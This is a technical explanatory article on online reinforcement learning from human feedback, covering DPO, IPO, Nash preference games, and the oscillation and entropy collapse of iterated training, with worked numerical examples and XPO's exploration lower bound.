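# Exploration in online reinforcement learning from human feedback and how training is kept stable

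## Online training on human preferences: the loop and its objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using people's judgements of its behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward function that engineers write in advance. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues trace the modern form of RLHF to two 2011 papers that independently proposed learning from qualitative feedback such as comparisons. With language models, a person typically reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is easier than giving each a reliable score.

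Offline training uses a fixed set of people's comparisons of responses, often ones generated by other models. In online RLHF, people compare responses from the current model, and the new comparisons are used to update it. This repeats over many rounds, so each update changes the data for the next one.

### One round of the loop

Researchers treat the language model as a policy π, which assigns each response y a probability π(y | x) given a prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

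1. Sample a prompt x from a pool.
2. Generate two responses to it from the current policy.
3. Ask an annotator which is better, and record the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻.
4. Add the labelled pair to the comparisons from earlier rounds.
5. Fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, to all the comparisons so far.
6. Update the policy towards responses with higher scores, with a penalty for leaving π_ref, and start again.

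Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, call step 2 in this plain form passive exploration because new responses come only from the policy's randomness and nothing in training rewards novelty. The two responses can also come from different policies, and Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, write the loop with one policy for each response. Much of the research on exploration concerns how to choose the second policy.

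Implementations differ in how often they update the policy. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses "iterative RLHF" to mean collecting a large batch of pairs between updates, because updating a language model takes a lot of compute, and distinguishes this from updating after every pair. Implementations also differ in who labels the pairs, and the annotator is often a model. Dong and colleagues trained a preference model on public datasets to replace human raters, whom open-source projects can seldom afford. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), the current policy generates several candidates per prompt and another language model labels the pairs. Much of the evidence on learning from human feedback therefore comes from experiments that learn a model's preferences.

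Offline training keeps only steps 5 and 6. This is cheaper and simpler, but the data stay fixed while the policy changes. Dong and colleagues cite a 2022 Anthropic training run in which the average ratio of the new policy's probability for a response to the starting policy's exceeded e²⁵, or roughly 70 billion, during training. A dataset of ordinary size from the starting model would contain almost no responses with ratios that high.

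### From comparisons to a policy

Step 5 needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model: each response has a scalar reward r(x, y), and the difference in reward fixes the probability of winning,

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most probable.

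Step 6 then maximises the KL-regularised objective

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. The KL weight β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, where pure reward maximisation would pile everything onto a single high-scoring answer.

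This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, it equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from π to the policy

π⋆(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The maximum therefore lies at π⋆ itself. In words, the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over β.

Take one prompt with three responses. A is the reference policy's habitual answer, B is somewhat better, and C is the best but rare.

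| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 44.8% | 0.3% |
| B | 1 | 29% | 50.5% | 16.3% |
| C | 2 | 1% | 4.7% | 83.4% |

At β = 1, the reweighting multiplies the odds of C relative to A by e², about 7, and C stays rare. At β = 0.2, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and C dominates. Lowering β therefore makes the ideal policy depend more on responses that the reference policy rarely produces.

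Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

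L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)))].

The policy's own log-ratio, multiplied by β, now serves as the reward. In the table, at β = 1, C's log-ratio is log(4.7/1) ≈ 1.55 and A's is log(44.8/70) ≈ −0.45. The difference is 2, the same as the gap in reward. A gradient step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and the push is stronger when the current log-ratios rank the pair wrongly. DPO merges steps 5 and 6 of the loop into one.

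Rafailov and colleagues designed the loss for a static dataset, but it is also convenient for online use because the formula doesn't depend on where the pairs come from. However, if every comparison so far is between responses A and B, the loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities, and any probability for a third response C fits the data equally well.

### When preferences run in a circle

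Bradley–Terry rules out cycles, since r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁) is impossible. Groups of people can produce them all the same. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a small case with three people and three responses:

- The first person ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂.
- The second ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁.
- The third ranks them y₁, y₂, y₃.

Even if each member of a group ranks three responses consistently, the group's preferences can form a cycle. When a random member judges each pair, y₁ can beat y₂, y₂ can beat y₃, and y₃ can beat y₁, each with probability 2/3. The term general preferences covers this case. It assumes only a table of pairwise win probabilities, which need not come from any reward.

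With no top response to aim for, Munos and colleagues treat alignment as a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each tries to win the comparison. With the KL penalties included, the first policy's payoff is

J_β(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. The game is symmetric, so both sides play the same policy π⋆ at equilibrium, and no opponent can get a payoff above one half against it. The KL terms make the equilibrium unique because, according to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), they make the payoff strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other.

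The distance from equilibrium is the duality gap. For a policy π it is the best payoff that any challenger could get against π, minus the worst payoff that π could get against any opponent:

gap(π) = max J_β(π₁, π) − min J_β(π, π₂).

If the policy always answers y₁, a challenger that always answers y₃ wins two thirds of the time, so the gap without the penalties is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A policy that mixes the three responses evenly wins half its comparisons against any challenger, so this gap is zero.

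Whether the extra generality is worth having is partly an empirical matter. Dong and colleagues concede that Bradley–Terry may miss complex preferences but defend it as a useful approximation. Munos and colleagues counter with a version of the cycle in which one type of person is slightly rarer than the others. Maximising a fitted reward then gives a policy that always picks the same response, and a tiny change in the population flips which response it picks, while the equilibrium stays close to an even mixture. They add that the two objectives can favour different policies even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. If only some policies are allowed, the one with the highest expected reward can narrowly lose to another in direct comparison. These arguments concern which objective to choose. Munos and colleagues also report summarisation experiments, but these do not settle which method works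 better, and they say they did not intend them to.

A standard way to approach the equilibrium is mirror descent, an update that improves the policy while a KL penalty keeps it near its previous version. Written out for this game, with η as the step size, one step is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)).

Responses that beat the current policy gain probability, and a small share of the reference policy comes back in at every step.

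### The policy makes its own data

The current policy determines which comparisons are collected, and those comparisons determine the next policy. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a coupled problem of optimisation and coverage, because the learner finds out about the win probabilities only through costly queries that its own policy selects.

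The three-response example shows how this can go wrong without an error in any single step. In the first round the policy is the reference policy, so C appears in about 2% of pairs, and a hundred pairs have a 13% chance of containing no C. Suppose that happens, and the fit correctly places B 1 above A but leaves the untested C level with A. With β = 0.2, the next policy gives B a probability of about 98% and cuts C from 1% to 0.02%. Only one pair in roughly 2,200 will then contain C, the best response, so the missing evidence becomes harder to collect.

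Cyclic preferences add a second form of the coupling. Munos and colleagues prove that when no Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that generated the responses. If a policy almost always answers y₁ in the rock-paper-scissors group, nearly all the informative comparisons are against y₁, and the fitted reward ranks y₃ highest. A policy that follows this reward closely moves to y₃. If each refit uses only fresh samples, the next reward ranks y₂ highest, and the one after that leads the policy back to y₁.

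Four ideas from learning theory recur in work on this problem.

**Coverage** is how well the collected comparisons represent the responses that a good policy, or a strong opponent, would produce. One common measure is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the good policy and its probability under the policy that generated the data. For data from the reference policy in the table, that ratio is 4.7 at β = 1 and 83 at β = 0.2. Offline guarantees depend heavily on coverage. As Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, the fixed dataset has to be close to what an optimally aligned model would generate.

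**Optimism** means rating poorly tested responses higher than the data justify, so that they get tried. If the fit had assigned the unseen C a reward of 2, C would have appeared in nearly every pair of the next round. If C had been terrible, that one round would have been bad, and its comparisons would then have corrected the estimate.

**Pessimism** means treating poorly tested responses with caution, so that the policy stays near what the data support. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses pessimism for offline training, where no later comparison can correct an overestimate of a response's quality, and active exploration when new labels are available.

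**Regret** is the total shortfall against the best policy over all rounds, J(π⋆) − J(πₜ) summed over t. If regret after T rounds grows like √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks like 1/√T; if it grows in proportion to T, the average shortfall does not shrink. Under general preferences, the duality gap replaces the reward shortfall. Regret includes the shortfall from every bad response tried during training, so exploration reduces total regret only if the later improvement outweighs the shortfall it adds.

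### Four ways for training to fail

Researchers report several kinds of trouble in such loops, and the symptoms differ.

A policy can stabilize, appear to be training well and improve on the reference policy, yet miss a better response because that response never entered the comparisons, and the training data won't reveal the omission. Nan and colleagues note that when β is small, passive online DPO may need exponentially many rounds to find a high-reward response that the reference policy almost never produces.

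Oscillation is the opposite symptom, in which the policy never settles and moves back and forth or around a cycle. An average over past policies may still be good. Munos and colleagues point out that in games, standard methods often guarantee only that this average approaches the equilibrium, while the latest policy, which a developer would normally deploy, can keep circling it.

In entropy collapse, the policy puts nearly all its probability on one or a few responses. This is a failure if the policy narrows further than the objective warrants, or so early that both responses in each pair are nearly the same and comparing them provides little information. Some concentration can be correct, since the exact optimum in the table gives C 83% of the probability at β = 0.2.

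The policy first gets better and then gets worse, but the score it trains on may keep rising, so the late decline is visible only under a separate judge. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, saw this rise and fall on all four of their datasets as the policy drifted from its starting point, in both online and offline training. They attributed it to over-optimisation of an imperfect proxy for quality.

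These can occur together. A collapsed policy will also miss responses, and a falling win rate could have any of several causes.

### History: from offline to online training, 2022–2024

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, credits a 2020 project on summarisation with an early version of repeated feedback collection. The fullest early account for a general assistant is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The Anthropic team had noticed that its reward models became less reliable at high scores and suspected that they had too little data there. So the team had crowdworkers compare responses from its best current policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained new reward models and policies roughly every week.

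They also compared two training runs in a controlled test. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset. The other used the same number, split equally among original data, data from models that picked the best of several samples, and data from the online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model, so the gain did not come from extra data or better settings, though the test does not separate the effect of the online data from that of the best-of-several data. The same paper raised an early concern that RLHF tends to reduce a policy's entropy, making its output less varied, which would narrow the data that the policy collects. The team partly countered this by deploying several snapshots at once.

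DPO moved the open-source community toward offline training in 2023. It needed no sampling during training and no separate reward model, and many projects ran it once over comparisons between other models' responses. That same year, Meta's Llama 2 project kept collecting feedback in rounds. In December 2023, Xiong and colleagues combined the two approaches in a theory of iterative DPO that keeps the original reference policy fixed throughout. They mention two concurrent projects with related designs. One replaced the reference policy with the previous round's model, and the other had the language model judge its own responses.

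In February 2024, Guo, Zhang and colleagues moved the labelling inside the training loop in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At each iteration, the current model produces two responses and a second language model picks the better one. Human labels at that pace would have cost too much, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). In May, Dong and colleagues published a full open recipe for online training.

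The same month, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sampling from the current policy mattered by training with the same loss and changing only the source of the responses. The online runs used a preference model trained on the offline dataset, so they had no new human information. Online training still did better for a given distance from the starting model, and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though by a smaller margin on two of them. In follow-up tests, offline training improved when its data resembled the starting policy's own responses, while the greater diversity of online data did not explain the difference well. They worked with T5 models and public datasets, and warned that stronger models might behave differently.

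By the end of 2024, some of the debate had shifted to combining existing preference data with labels collected during training. Bose and colleagues observed that collecting live labels costs more than reusing old comparisons, and proposed using the old data to shrink the space that online exploration has to search.

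## Repeated training on a model's own samples: oscillation and collapse

Online training can oscillate or collapse even when every comparison is accurate and every fit is exact. In February 2026, four researchers isolated this effect by replacing language-model training with a formula that computes each round's policy from the previous one. The formula assumes unlimited, error-free comparisons, so any instability must come from the repetition. It is based on identity preference optimisation (IPO), a 2023 alternative to DPO that has an exact solution even when preferences are cyclic (A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A).

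### IPO and its exact solution

IPO does not fit a reward. It maximises the policy's win rate against a fixed source of responses μ, minus the usual penalty:

E[P(y ≻ μ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where P(y ≻ μ) is the probability that y beats a random response from μ. This is the KL-regularised objective with the win rate in place of the reward, so its solution has the same form:

π⋆(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ)/β).

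A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so IPO can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β). *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses this limit to explain why IPO resists over-optimisation. DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL penalty.

In practice, developers minimise a squared loss on pairs from μ:

L_IPO(π) = E[(log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) − 1/(2β))²].

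Suppose one response beats another 90% of the time. For nine labels in ten, the loss pulls the gap between the two responses' log-ratios towards 1/(2β), and for the tenth it pulls the gap towards −1/(2β), so the average target is (0.9 − 0.5)/β. At β = 0.2 the gap is 2, and the odds between the responses change by a factor of about 7. DPO trained on the same pair makes β times the gap equal the log-odds of the preference, log 9, so the gap is about 11 and the odds change by a factor of about 59,000.

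IPO's solution depends on μ, even with unlimited data. For example, among three responses, y₁ might beat each of the others 55% of the time, while y₂ beats y₃ 95% of the time. If μ is uniform, y₂ has the highest win rate (63%, against 53% for y₁), so IPO favours y₂ although y₁ beats it. If μ mostly produces y₁, IPO favours y₁. The four researchers prove that whenever one response beats all the others, some choice of μ makes IPO favour it, but no single μ works for every set of preferences.

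### The map from one round to the next

In the online version, the policy from round t supplies some of the samples and part of the reference for round t + 1. Three settings control how much of each it supplies.

- **α** is the share of the reference that follows the current policy. The reference in round t is proportional to πₜ^α · π_ref^(1−α). It stays fixed at α = 0, and at α = 1 it is simply the latest policy. Developers do refresh the reference during training, which is why the researchers included this setting.
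- **λ** is the on-policy share of the sampling. A response comes from the current policy with probability λ and otherwise from a fixed source π₀, so μₜ = λπₜ + (1 − λ)π₀.
- **β** is the KL weight.

If each round solves IPO exactly, the next policy is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(P(y ≻ μₜ)/β).

If the policy stops changing, πₜ₊₁ and πₜ are the same policy π, and collecting the powers of π on one side gives

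π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ μ)/(β(1 − α))).

A partly moving reference has the same equilibrium as a fixed reference with the smaller KL weight β(1 − α). At α = 0.95, β = 1 has the same long-run effect as β = 0.05 with a fixed reference. At α = 1, the long-run penalty disappears.

With fully on-policy sampling, the resting point is the Nash equilibrium of the KL-penalised preference game at that smaller weight. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved this for a fixed reference in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. They also showed that online IPO's average gradient points in the same direction as self-play's, where a policy trains to beat a copy of itself. The remaining question is whether repeated rounds reach the resting point.

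### Why cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate

In the earlier rock-paper-scissors cycle (y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, y₃ beats y₁), each win now has probability 1/2 + a. If the reference and the fixed source are both uniform, the uniform policy is a resting point, because every response wins half the time against it.

Now move the policy slightly away, by amounts δ = (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) that sum to zero. Near the uniform policy, the next deviation is

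δ′ = αδ + (λ/(3β)) · Aδ, where Aδ = a · (δ₂ − δ₃, δ₃ − δ₁, δ₁ − δ₂).

The term αδ is what the moving reference retains of the old deviation. The other term comes from the changed win rates. If the policy produces too much y₁, this helps y₃, which beats y₁, and hurts y₂, which loses to it. Multiplying out shows that Aδ is always at right angles to δ and √3 · a times as long. By Pythagoras, each round therefore multiplies the size of the deviation by

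√(α² + a²λ²/(3β²)).

If α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1, deviations grow and the policy spirals away from the resting point. At α = 1 this happens for every β, as long as some of the sampling is on-policy.

Take a = 0.3, so that each winning response wins 80% of the time, with α = 0.5 and λ = 1. The condition becomes 0.25 + 0.03/β² > 1, and the resting point is unstable for β below 0.2. Starting from 40% y₁ and 30% each of the others, the map gives these policies (percentages for y₁ / y₂ / y₃, rounded):

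| Round | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 / 30 / 30 | 40 / 30 / 30 |
| 1 | 36 / 23 / 42 | 36 / 29 / 35 |
| 2 | 18 / 31 / 51 | 33 / 30 / 37 |
| 3 | 11 / 67 / 22 | 31 / 33 / 36 |
| 4 | 50 / 46 / 3 | 31 / 35 / 34 |
| 5 | 87 / 6 / 7 | 33 / 35 / 32 |
| 6 | 23 / 1 / 77 | 34 / 34 / 32 |

At β = 0.1, the most likely answer shifts from y₁ to y₃, then to y₂, then back to y₁, and the swings grow larger. A developer who stopped at round 5 would deploy a model that nearly always answers y₁, while stopping one round later would give a model that mostly answers y₃. At β = 0.3, the policy cycles in the same order but approaches the uniform mixture.

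A separate theorem guarantees convergence from any starting policy that gives every response some probability. It requires

α + λ‖A‖/(2β) < 1,

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector, here √3 · a ≈ 0.52. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, this means β above about 0.52.

Neither theorem applies between 0.2 and 0.52. The multiplier is below 1 there, so a policy that starts close enough to uniform will return to it, but no proof covers policies that start farther away. The gap exists because the convergence theorem is conservative. It adds the two terms as if they pointed in the same direction, although they are at right angles near the uniform policy. It also uses the maximum sensitivity of any policy to a change in win rates, which is 1/2, while the uniform policy's sensitivity is 1/3. The threshold of 0.52 is therefore safe, but oscillation does not necessarily begin just below it.

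### What steadies the cycle, and at what cost

The researchers recommend a smaller α, a smaller on-policy share or a larger β. The advice on α applies when β is fixed, but changing α alone also changes the long-run penalty β(1 − α). Suppose a developer wants that penalty to be 0.1. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the example is exactly at the boundary of instability. With α = 0.9 and β = 1, the resting point is the same but the multiplier is 0.92, so small deviations shrink. The larger α is safer here because the larger β makes each step smaller. Mirror descent, the kind of update used in Nan and colleagues' ENPO, works the same way.

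Off-policy samples help by weakening the sideways push, because the win rates against a fixed source don't change as the policy moves. In the unstable β = 0.1 case, the multiplier drops below 1 once fewer than half the samples are on-policy.

With a fixed sampling source, training may settle on a policy that is easy to beat. Suppose the source answers y₁ 80% of the time and the other two answers 10% each. With β = 0.1 and a fixed uniform reference, the map converges at once to a policy that answers y₃ 88% of the time. This policy is stable and has learned to beat its data source, but a challenger that always answers y₂ would beat it in 73% of comparisons.

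Other update rules can converge even when preferences are cyclic. *GARIP* (2026) describes the same orbiting in two-player zero-sum games when both sides follow their gradients, and proves that a pull towards a running average of past policies restores convergence if the policies start near the equilibrium. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, use no reference policy. Their update, optimistic multiplicative weights, extrapolates from the last two rounds to predict the next payoff; "optimistic" refers to this forecast, not to exploration. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium whenever some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, as in rock-paper-scissors.

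### Why a clear ranking can end in collapse

When preferences contain no cycles, the danger is entropy collapse. The relevant theorem assumes strongly transitive preferences, meaning that the responses can be ranked so that a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent. It also assumes that each response does strictly better than the next one down against at least one opponent. The standard Bradley–Terry model meets these conditions whenever the rewards are distinct.

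In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%. C's win rate is higher than B's by 0.15 against A and by 0.23 against B or C, so its lead is between those figures for any mixture the policy produces. At α = 1 and β = 1, each round therefore multiplies the odds of C over B by between 1.16 and 1.26. C overtakes B within 23 rounds, and the odds keep growing because the reference moves with the policy and no longer pulls it back. The probability of C tends to 1 and the policy's entropy tends to 0.

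For α below 1, the fixed part of the reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can come arbitrarily close to it. The researchers prove that, after enough rounds, the top response has a probability of at least

1 − 1/(exp(λδ/(2β(1 − α))) − 1).

Here δ is (1 − λ) times the smallest gap between consecutively ranked responses, measured against the fixed source π₀. The bound approaches 1 as β(1 − α) shrinks.

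The researchers conclude that a more diverse fixed reference cannot fundamentally prevent this. In the resting-point formula, the reference policy adds a fixed amount to the log-odds between two responses, while the preference term is the lead divided by β(1 − α), which grows without limit as β(1 − α) approaches zero. In the example with α = 0.95, β = 1 and on-policy sampling, the resting point gives C about 76%. Replacing the reference with a uniform one, the most diverse possible, raises that to 99%, because the original reference gave C only 1%.

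The reference policy still matters at any particular setting, because one that strongly favours weaker responses can delay or offset the concentration. The bound above omits this effect, which enters the proof as a term for the reference policy's own log-odds. Mixing in off-policy samples is a remedy for oscillation but not a general protection against collapse, although the bound makes a small on-policy share λ look protective. Under the map, the odds still grow at α = 1 even with no on-policy samples, because comparisons with off-policy opponents also show that C is better than B.

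Whether the concentration is harmful depends on the preferences behind it. If C is the best answer for everyone, 99% may be acceptable, though a developer who chose β = 1 would not have expected it. Concentration is worse when the win rates average over people who disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer y₁ and 40% always prefer y₂. At α = 1 and β = 0.2, each round multiplies the odds of y₁ by 1.65, and within 20 rounds the model almost never gives the minority's answer.

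*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) gives a counterexample from a related setting, in which a generative model retrains on its own samples after people or reward models filter them. Filtering by several different rewards provably prevents collapse and leaves a stable distribution with several peaks. In the experiments, diversity fell quickly when one objective dominated. The result suggests that pooling everyone's preferences into one win rate is part of the problem, though it doesn't transfer directly to IPO, which trains on pairwise comparisons.

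### The same analysis for DPO

The researchers repeat the analysis for DPO in an appendix. DPO has no closed-form solution for general preferences, so each round fits Bradley–Terry scores to the win rates and then reweights the reference by the exponential of those scores over β. The rock-paper-scissors condition becomes

α² + 16a²λ²/(3β²) ≥ 1.

In the earlier example, with a = 0.3, α = 0.5 and λ = 1, this puts the threshold at β = 0.8, four times as high as for IPO. This is because DPO works with log-odds, which change four times as fast as the win probability near an even split. The same β is therefore a weaker restraint in DPO than in IPO.

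The matching convergence theorem is too conservative to guide practice, and it doesn't cover fully on-policy sampling. With three responses, a uniform fixed source and α = λ = 0.5, it requires β to be above at least 144, whereas the instability condition at a = 0.3 holds only for β up to 0.4.

Iterated DPO can also collapse. When a Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly, the fitted scores equal the true rewards up to a constant, whatever the sampling, so only β(1 − α) affects how concentrated the final policy is. With α = 0.8 and β = 1, iterated DPO on A, B and C ends at the policy that is optimal for a fixed reference and β = 0.2, which gives C a probability of 83%. When no Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, the sampling also affects the result, as Munos and colleagues found for fitted rewards.

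### Simulations with HelpSteer scores

To test the map on less tidy preferences, the researchers used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 model responses that people had scored for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took prompts with at least four responses and picked four for each. For every pair of responses, they chose one attribute at random and converted the difference in scores into a win probability with the function σ. Of the resulting 7,497 preference matrices, they kept the 4,924 that were strongly transitive and the 118 that were cyclic.

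They ran the map for 3,000 rounds on each matrix, starting from a uniform policy with a uniform reference. Their stability conditions depend on β and λ only through the ratio λ/β, so they fixed λ at 0.5 and varied λ/β and α.

On an example matrix with a cycle, the policy converged at α = 0.45 and λ/β = 0.4 (β = 1.25). Raising λ/β to 8 (β ≈ 0.06) made it oscillate persistently. The paper also reports persistent oscillation at α = 0.9 and λ/β = 0.4, but this is hard to reconcile with the map, because the multiplier at the resting point is at most 0.91 for the printed matrix, which implies a spiral that dies out. On a strongly transitive example, the policy put all its probability on the best response at α = 0.95.

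Across the cyclic matrices, the average oscillation size rose with both α and λ/β, though it varied widely between matrices. Across the transitive matrices, raising either α or λ/β drove the final entropy close to zero. When λ was varied separately from β, however, a larger on-policy share slightly raised the final entropy, the opposite of what the paper's collapse bound suggests. In the DPO simulations, oscillation depended strongly on β and λ but only slightly on α.

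These results only weakly support the researchers' view that oscillation is common in preferences from real human feedback. People supplied the scores, but the cycles came from choosing an attribute at random for each pair, so one pair might be compared on correctness and the next on verbosity. Even with this random choice, only 1.6% of the matrices were cyclic. The simulations show how the map behaves on irregular matrices, but not how often people's direct comparisons form cycles.

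They also added noise to the two example matrices by replacing each win probability with the average of five simulated comparisons. Convergence, oscillation and collapse all still occurred. But they drew the noise once and kept it for the whole run, and every pair got the same number of comparisons. In real online training, a response that the policy rarely produces gets few comparisons.

### From four responses to a language model

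None of this work involved training a language model, and the theorems become less informative as the number of responses grows. For K responses with arbitrary preferences, the general guarantee holds when α + λ(K − 1)/(4β) < 1. With α = 0.5 and on-policy sampling, β must exceed 1.5 for four responses and about 500 for a thousand. A language model can produce far more than a thousand responses to a prompt. The researchers give a better bound for cases where most pairs are exact ties, but nobody has shown that real preferences include that many ties.

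The map also solves each round exactly, whereas developers take many small gradient steps, which should damp the rotation. And a language model's responses share parameters, so raising the probability of one changes the probabilities of others in ways the map leaves out.

Calandriello and colleagues ran the closest experiment in actual training, comparing online IPO with IPO-MD, a version that samples from a mixture of the current and reference policies. IPO-MD averages the two models' log-probabilities at every token, whereas the map's mixture takes some responses from each model. They trained a 770-million-parameter model for up to 30,000 steps to summarise articles, with a larger model labelling the pairs, and used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO won 51.5% of comparisons against IPO-MD, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so mixing made no detectable difference. Both won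 about 60% against online DPO. The experiment doesn't test the map's predictions directly, because they kept the reference fixed and evaluated the best checkpoint from each method, which could hide late oscillation.

Preferences may also change during training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models users whose preferences drift towards the latest model's outputs. The model then changes the win probabilities it is trained on, so theorems that assume a fixed matrix of win probabilities don't cover this case.

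For the study of exploration, the map's largest omission is that it does not model missing data. It uses the exact win rate of every response, including ones that the policy would produce once in a million samples. In the earlier example, C vanished because no early pair contained it, but the map would have kept raising C's probability. The map also has no exploration bonus. On-policy sampling causes the instability in the oscillation theorem, and a bonus that shifts probability towards poorly tested responses could make the cycle better or worse.

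## XPO: adding optimism to online DPO

Online DPO can fail even when preferences contain no cycles and the developer solves every update exactly, because the policy learns only about responses it happens to produce. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this failure can last for exponentially many rounds, and proposed a remedy, XPO, which adds one term to the DPO loss.

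### A good response that almost never appears

Suppose the reference policy gives the best response, C, a probability of 0.0001. C has a reward of 1, every other response has a reward of 0, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies C's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which raises its probability to about 69%. But with two draws per round from the reference policy, there is a 37% chance that C does not appear in the first 5,000 rounds.

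Until C appears, the comparisons affect only how the policy divides probability among the ordinary responses, so C is no more likely to appear in the next round than in the last.

Lowering β makes the problem much worse. If one response's reward exceeds the others' by Δ, the optimal policy assigns it at least half the probability whenever the reference policy assigns it more than about e^(−Δ/β). With Δ = 1, that threshold is about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 1 in 485 million at β = 0.05. Halving β squares the number of samples that passive exploration may need to find such a response.

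### The lower bound for passive online DPO

Xie and colleagues' proof uses a single prompt with two responses, a with reward 1 and b with reward 1/2. The reference policy chooses response a with probability ε = e^(−1/(8β)). They show that for any β below about 0.087, with constant probability, every policy online DPO produces in the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best achievable J by at least 1/8.

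The argument has three steps.

1. While the policy equals the reference, both responses in a round are b with probability at least 1 − 2ε. The chance that this happens in all of the first 1/(2ε) rounds is about 37% when ε is small.
2. When both responses are b, their log-ratios cancel and the DPO loss is log 2 for every policy. The reference policy is therefore still a minimiser, and the proof lets the learner keep it.
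3. Always answering a would gain at least 1/4 in reward over the reference. The KL penalty for doing so is β · log(1/ε), which is exactly 1/8, so at least 1/8 of the gain remains.

The exponential comes from the mismatch between the first and third steps. The KL penalty for reaching a rare response grows with the logarithm of its rarity, but the number of draws needed to find it grows in proportion to its rarity.

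| β | Reference probability of a | Rounds covered by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.02 | 0.19% | 259 |
| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

The bound is small at β = 0.05 and large at β = 0.01. These values of β depend on the reward scale, since multiplying β and all the rewards by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. At β = 0.1, which developers use, the bound reaches 134,000 rounds if the reward gap is 5 instead of 1/2. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 5 means that the better response wins 99.3% of comparisons. Passive exploration is therefore most at risk when a rare response is far better than the usual ones, as a correct proof might be.

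The second step relies on a tie between the only two policies Xie and colleagues allow, the reference and the optimum, which fit the uninformative data equally well. A learner that broke the tie in favor of the optimum would find it by luck. Keeping the reference is more realistic, because gradient descent that starts there gets a gradient of zero from such pairs. However, the proof doesn't account for parameter sharing in a language model, where training on other prompts could raise or lower a's probability before anyone has compared it.

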